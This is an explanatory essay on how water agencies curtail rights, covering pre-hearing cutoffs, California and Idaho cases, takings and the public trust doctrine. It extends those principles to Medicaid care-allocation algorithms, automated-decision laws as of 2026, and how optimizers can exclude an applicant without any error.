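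An invented case shows why water agencies can often cut off a user before holding a hearing. A junior user takes 10 cfs, or about 20 acre-feet a day, and a hearing would take 30 days. If the agency waits and the cutoff was justified, senior users lose 600 acre-feet. If it acts at once and the cutoff was a mistake, the junior loses 600. Suppose the agency is right nine times in ten. Seniors would then lose an average of 540 acre-feet if it waits, while the junior would lose an average of 60 if it acts at once. Waiting does less harm only if an acre-foot is worth more than nine times as much to the junior as to the seniors, which might be true if an orchard would die without the water. The argument also depends on the agency's accuracy, which a hearing is supposed to test.

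Idaho's courts have accepted this reasoning. In *Clear Springs Foods v. Spackman*, groundwater pumpers complained that the state had ordered them to stop without a hearing. The Idaho Supreme Court agreed that they were entitled to due process, but held that the hearing could come afterward, because waiting for it could seriously harm the senior user. In an earlier case, *Nettleton v. Higginson*, the court had pointed out that in a shortage someone is bound to go without water.

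California's courts also let the water board act before holding hearings when it must move quickly, if people can seek review afterwards. Green Nylen and colleagues conclude that the board may order an immediate curtailment if it can explain why speed matters and does not create an undue risk of error. Separate hearings for every diverter in a large watershed would take years.

### California's oldest rights

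In 2015 the board offered no hearing. On June 12, in the fourth year of a drought, it wrote to users in the Sacramento and San Joaquin watersheds whose rights dated from between 1903 and 1914, before the state's permit system began. It told them there was too little water to satisfy their rights, and that they had to stop diverting immediately and confirm that they had stopped. Several irrigation districts sued.

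A Sacramento judge found that the board could not make such demands without first holding a hearing. On July 15 the board withdrew the order to stop, but said that there was still too little water and that it might penalize anyone who took water without a right to it. The judge accepted this version, but it gave the districts little practical relief, since a district that kept pumping could still be penalized if the board's figures were right.

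In 2018 a Santa Clara County judge ruled that the notices had violated due process, because users had no hearing beforehand and no other chance to challenge the figures. The board did not appeal that ruling, so the higher court did not consider it. The ruling does not rule out Green Nylen and colleagues' view that a prompt hearing afterwards can be enough, because these users were not offered one.

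The board appealed on whether it had the authority to make the cuts, and lost. In *California Water Curtailment Cases* (2022), the California Court of Appeal interpreted a statute that makes it a trespass to divert water "subject to this division other than as authorized in this division". The division is the part of the Water Code that contains the permit system. The court held that the statute lets the board stop people who have no valid old right or who take more than their right allows, but does not let it enforce date order among valid pre-1914 rights when there is too little water for all of them. When the legislature created the permit system in 1913, it took care to leave existing rights alone.

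The board still has other powers over these rights. The judges noted that its emergency regulations have no such limit, and that the 2015 cuts might well have been lawful if the board had used them. In 2020 another appeal court had upheld cuts to riparian and pre-1914 rights under emergency rules that protected salmon, according to Kronick Moskovitz Tiedemann & Girard's *Stanford Vina Ranch Irrigation Company v. State of California*. The same cut, based on the same data, can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on which power the agency uses, even if the allocator's ranking is perfect.

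Senate Bill 389, signed in 2023, lets California's water board investigate whether a claimed riparian or pre-1914 right is valid. Assembly Bill 1337, which would have let the board curtail rights of any age without an emergency, did not become law.

The appeal court ruled more than seven years after the June 2015 notices, although the shortage had lasted only about three months for many of the users who received them.

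### Errors that nobody reports

The Scott River's diverters had good reason to challenge a mistaken order. On the Shasta, however, the board missed some junior rights when it issued curtailment orders on September 10, 2021. It issued orders for the missing rights on October 12, then found more in April and July 2022. Some users therefore went more than ten months without an order they should have received.

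The users wrongly left off the agency's cutoff list had no reason to report the mistake. It hurt the fish and any senior user downstream, and those senior users could not easily have known which names were missing. Because an appeals process mostly finds people who were wrongly cut off, the agency has to audit its own list to find those it wrongly spared.

### Replacing the senior's water

A junior who would lose at a hearing may still be able to keep pumping by replacing the water that the senior loses. Idaho allows this through mitigation plans. Colorado has similar plans for augmentation, which usually need a water court's approval. These rules come close to giving juniors a right to compensate seniors with water.

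A junior rights holder owes a senior only the water the senior loses. Suppose a junior's farm pumps 100 acre-feet of groundwater, its crops consume 70, and the other 30 seep back to the river in time for the senior to use. The farm owes 70. Because groundwater moves slowly, the pumping might reduce the river by 40 acre-feet this summer and 30 the next. The farm has to replace the water on the same schedule, since water delivered in January does not help a senior whose canal runs dry in July.

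Mitigation can prevent much waste. Idaho's 2024 order threatened a huge area of crops to make up a fairly small shortfall in the canals. If the pumpers could buy the missing water from a reservoir, the canals would receive just as much water and the crops would survive.

But the senior takes on the risk that the replacement never arrives, which is why Idaho's rules include a check for a backup source. Sharing agreements carry a similar risk for juniors. In 2022, some senior users on the upper Russian River agreed to leave water for juniors whose rights the board had curtailed. The program started on June 30 and stopped on August 5, after federal regulators approved a reduction in the water arriving from the Potter Valley Project. The board then had to curtail some of the seniors too, which left them with no water to share.

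Approving a plan also takes time. If juniors propose one only after they receive an order, either their crops or the senior's go dry while officials review it. Outside water law, mitigation works only if there is a real substitute. A housing agency could offer a rent subsidy to a family that does not get an apartment, but a transplant service has nothing similar for most patients who need a liver.

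### When the state must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. Whether a water cut counts as a taking depends on what the water right included. During a drought in 2001, the Bureau of Reclamation stopped deliveries to farms in the Klamath Project, on the Oregon-California border, to protect two endangered fish species, a threatened salmon species, and the fishing rights of three tribes. The farmers sued for compensation.

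The farmers lost *Baley v. United States* in 2019 (decision on FindLaw). The project's water right dated from 1905, the Klamath Tribes' from time immemorial, and the Yurok and Hoopa Valley Tribes' from 1891 at the latest. A tribal right of this kind lets a tribe stop others from drawing the water below the level its fish need, though it does not let the tribe pump water for crops. The judges held that the farmers had no right to the water until the fish had what they needed, so the government had taken nothing from them.

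The farmers also argued that nobody had yet measured the tribes' rights, but the court held that federal rights do not have to be measured before the government protects them. According to the Native American Rights Fund, the tribes were entitled to at least as much water as the endangered-species rules required. Tribal claims that have not been measured are often missing from a state's ranking, but here federal officials could use the needs of the fish as a minimum.

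The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, Lost Coast Outpost reported, more than 18 years after the farmers first sued. Some farmers had lost earlier because their contracts protected the government from claims over shortages caused by drought or any "other cause."

A different group of farmers, who used water from California's State Water Project, did receive money. In 2001 a federal claims court ruled that the government had taken their water when it restricted pumping to protect fish, and the government later settled for $16.7 million. Another judge of that court criticized the ruling because it did not address whether state law gave the farmers a right to the water in those conditions.

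The farmers in *Baley* lost to claims older than their own. Under the public trust doctrine, a right holder can lose water even if nobody has an older claim. Los Angeles had held permits since 1940 to divert streams that feed Mono Lake, a salt lake. The lake shrank and became saltier, which threatened its birds and the brine shrimp they eat. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that the state keeps a duty to protect such waters for the public after it has granted rights to use them. Nobody can acquire a permanent right to harm those waters, so the state can reconsider an old permit without buying it back.

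The court required the state to weigh the lake against the city's needs and to protect the lake where feasible, but it did not order Los Angeles to stop diverting water. In 1994, 54 years after granting the permits, the state board limited the diversions until the lake reached a target level. Nevada's Supreme Court declined to go as far in a 2020 case about Walker Lake, holding that the public trust does not allow the state to reallocate water rights that courts have already settled.

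Neither *Baley* nor the Mono Lake case requires payment, but the kind of loss in *Baley* is easier to plan for. A farmer can at least ask which claims on the river are older, while it is much harder to predict what the public will value in 40 years. The argument for the Mono Lake rule is that officials in 1940 could not foresee the damage either, and without the rule the public would have had to live with their mistake or pay to undo it. An agency that wants the power to change an allocator's objective later should say so when people receive their entitlements. People would still bear the loss, but they could decide how much to risk on the present rules.

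### Formulas that cut disability care

Courts have applied similar principles to algorithms that allocate home care. The best-known American cases concern Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell sharply. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the adults affected, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Experts who later examined it found that the state had built it from a small, error-filled set of past records. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the state's budget notices probably violated due process because they did not explain why budgets had fallen. In 2016 a trial judge held that the formula was too unreliable to be constitutional.

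In Arkansas, nurses had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care each person received. In 2016 the state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into groups. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the algorithm, but it did so because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change.

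The Arkansas decision is consistent with the water cases. An agency can settle a question by general rule instead of holding thousands of individual hearings, but only if it adopts the rule properly. Buying software that changes how much care people receive counts as adopting such a rule, even if the agency treats it as a technical upgrade.

Medicaid generally has to continue existing services if a recipient appeals before a cut takes effect, but a river user usually has to stop taking water before getting a hearing. A mistake can do serious harm in both cases, but the state can pay for a few more weeks of care, while any extra water for a junior rights holder comes from a senior rights holder or the fish.

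### Laws on automated decisions in December 2026

Several laws now give people rights against automated decisions in general, though most of those rights are not yet usable.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What people can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Fully automated, with legal or similarly serious effects | Usually a human review and a chance to contest | In force |
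| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Doubtful until December 2, 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Materially influenced by software, including in health care, housing and public benefits | Notice, a description, data correction and human review | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Made by larger businesses without human involvement | Notice, information, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal | Start January 1, 2027 |

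Article 22 generally forbids fully automated decisions of this kind unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person consents. An agency might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. As of July 2026, a proposal to amend the regulation still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

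It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The EU's recent amendments, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses. The delay covers three sections of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in a later chapter that was due to apply from August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system. A person who lost a benefit could argue that Article 86 applies because the system is on the list, and the agency could reply that no system on the list counts as high-risk yet. Article 86 also excludes safety systems used in supplying water.

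The Colorado General Assembly repealed the state's 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Within 30 days of a bad outcome, an organization that used software in the decision must describe the decision and the software's role to the person affected. That person can ask to correct wrong data, but not a prediction or score. They can also ask for a review by someone who looks at the original evidence and does not simply accept the software's answer, but only where this is "commercially reasonable". The organization may withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so.

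The 2024 law would have required the main reasons for the decision, but the new statute requires a description of the decision and of the software's role. The new statute also exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. California's original drought model was an optimizer in a spreadsheet, so a similar tool for choosing patients might be exempt if a person analyzed its results.

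Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year between the final rules and when the duties begin (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

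Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares California's and Colorado's rules. California's do not apply if a trained person reviews the output and has the authority to change the decision, while Colorado's also cover software that only assists with a decision. California's list of decisions leaves out public benefits. Its opt-out suits a loan better than a shared pool, because an applicant who opts out still needs some of the hours or apartments that the software is dividing.

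### Left out without an error

Most of these rights help people find a mistake or a broken rule. An optimizer can leave someone out even when there is no mistake and no broken rule. Suppose an agency has 40 hours of home care a week and three applicants. Each must receive all the hours they need or none, and the optimizer allocates the hours to maximize total benefit.

| Applicant | Hours needed | Benefit | Benefit per hour |
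|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 50 | 2.0 |
| B | 20 | 38 | 1.9 |
| C | 20 | 36 | 1.8 |

A would benefit most, both in total and per hour. But B and C together need exactly 40 hours and have a combined benefit of 74, while A's hours do not fit alongside either of theirs. A therefore gets nothing, although A's file is correct and the agency has no rule against people like A.

The agency can still give true reasons. It can name the binding constraint, here the 40 hours, which is the limit that keeps the program from doing better. It can also rerun the program to see what would have changed the result.

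| What changes | Who receives care |
|---|---|
| Nothing | B and C |
| The agency has 45 hours | A and B |
| A needs only 20 hours | A and B |
| A's benefit is 75 | A |
| C withdraws | A |
| The agency has 65 hours | A, B and C |

If C withdraws, B loses care too, although nothing about B has changed. This never happens when users are ranked by date, because a user who leaves the list can only help the people below.

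The reasons for a cutoff are simpler when the good can be divided. A linear program can produce a shadow price, which is how much the best total would rise with one more unit of supply. In the earlier example of a river with 200 units, a unit was worth 1 on the farm, 2 in the factory and 4 in the town, so the shadow price is 4. The farm gets nothing because its use is worth less than that. It would receive water only if the river carried more than the 500 units needed to fill the other two claims.

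A may find it more useful to know how much the best total would fall if A were included. If the program has to give A care, the best total falls from 74 to 50, or by about a third. If it fell by only 1 percent, the difference would probably be smaller than the errors in the benefit estimates. The agency could not then honestly say that it denied A care because of the data, and it would do better to draw lots or use waiting time than to rely on the program's result.

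Reasons like these might satisfy European law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a bare formula is not an adequate explanation. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by explaining how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine the material and decide what the person may see.

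In A's case, the explanation would be that A would have received care if A had needed 20 hours instead of 25. This gives A a figure to check, but A can't choose to need less help, and some people might be tempted to understate their needs. Much of the outcome also depends on B and C, whose medical files A has no right to see. Water users are better off in this respect because their rights are generally public records.

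A's strongest objection is that the person who would benefit most should not lose because of how other people's hours happen to add up, and none of this answers it. Only the people who chose the objective can answer it. An agency that adopted the rule in public, before it knew who would apply, can reply that the rule helps two people instead of one. A may still think the rule is wrong, but knows whom to ask to change it. If the objective came with the software and no official approved it, the agency can explain the calculation but has no good answer to A's objection.

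### When an appeal succeeds

Suppose A appeals and proves that 20 hours would be enough. If the agency reruns the program, A and B receive care and C loses it. C took no part in the appeal and may not have known about it.

Water law lets other users take part when someone applies for a water right. Colorado's water courts publish a summary of new applications every month, and anyone who might lose water can object. This process is reasonable for a permanent right, but it could take longer than a single dry season.

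The agency could instead pay for 20 more hours, which moves the loss to taxpayers. It could let C keep the care and give A the next opening, but then A waits despite winning the appeal. It could also reserve some hours for successful appeals, but with 5 of the 40 hours in reserve, the program would choose only A, and B and C would be the ones to appeal. A reserve would be less disruptive among hundreds of applicants, though people who need care would still go without it while the agency held those hours.

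If the agency reruns the program, it should notify C before the hearing. C's care would then depend on whether A needs only 20 hours, and C may be the only person with a reason to question that figure.
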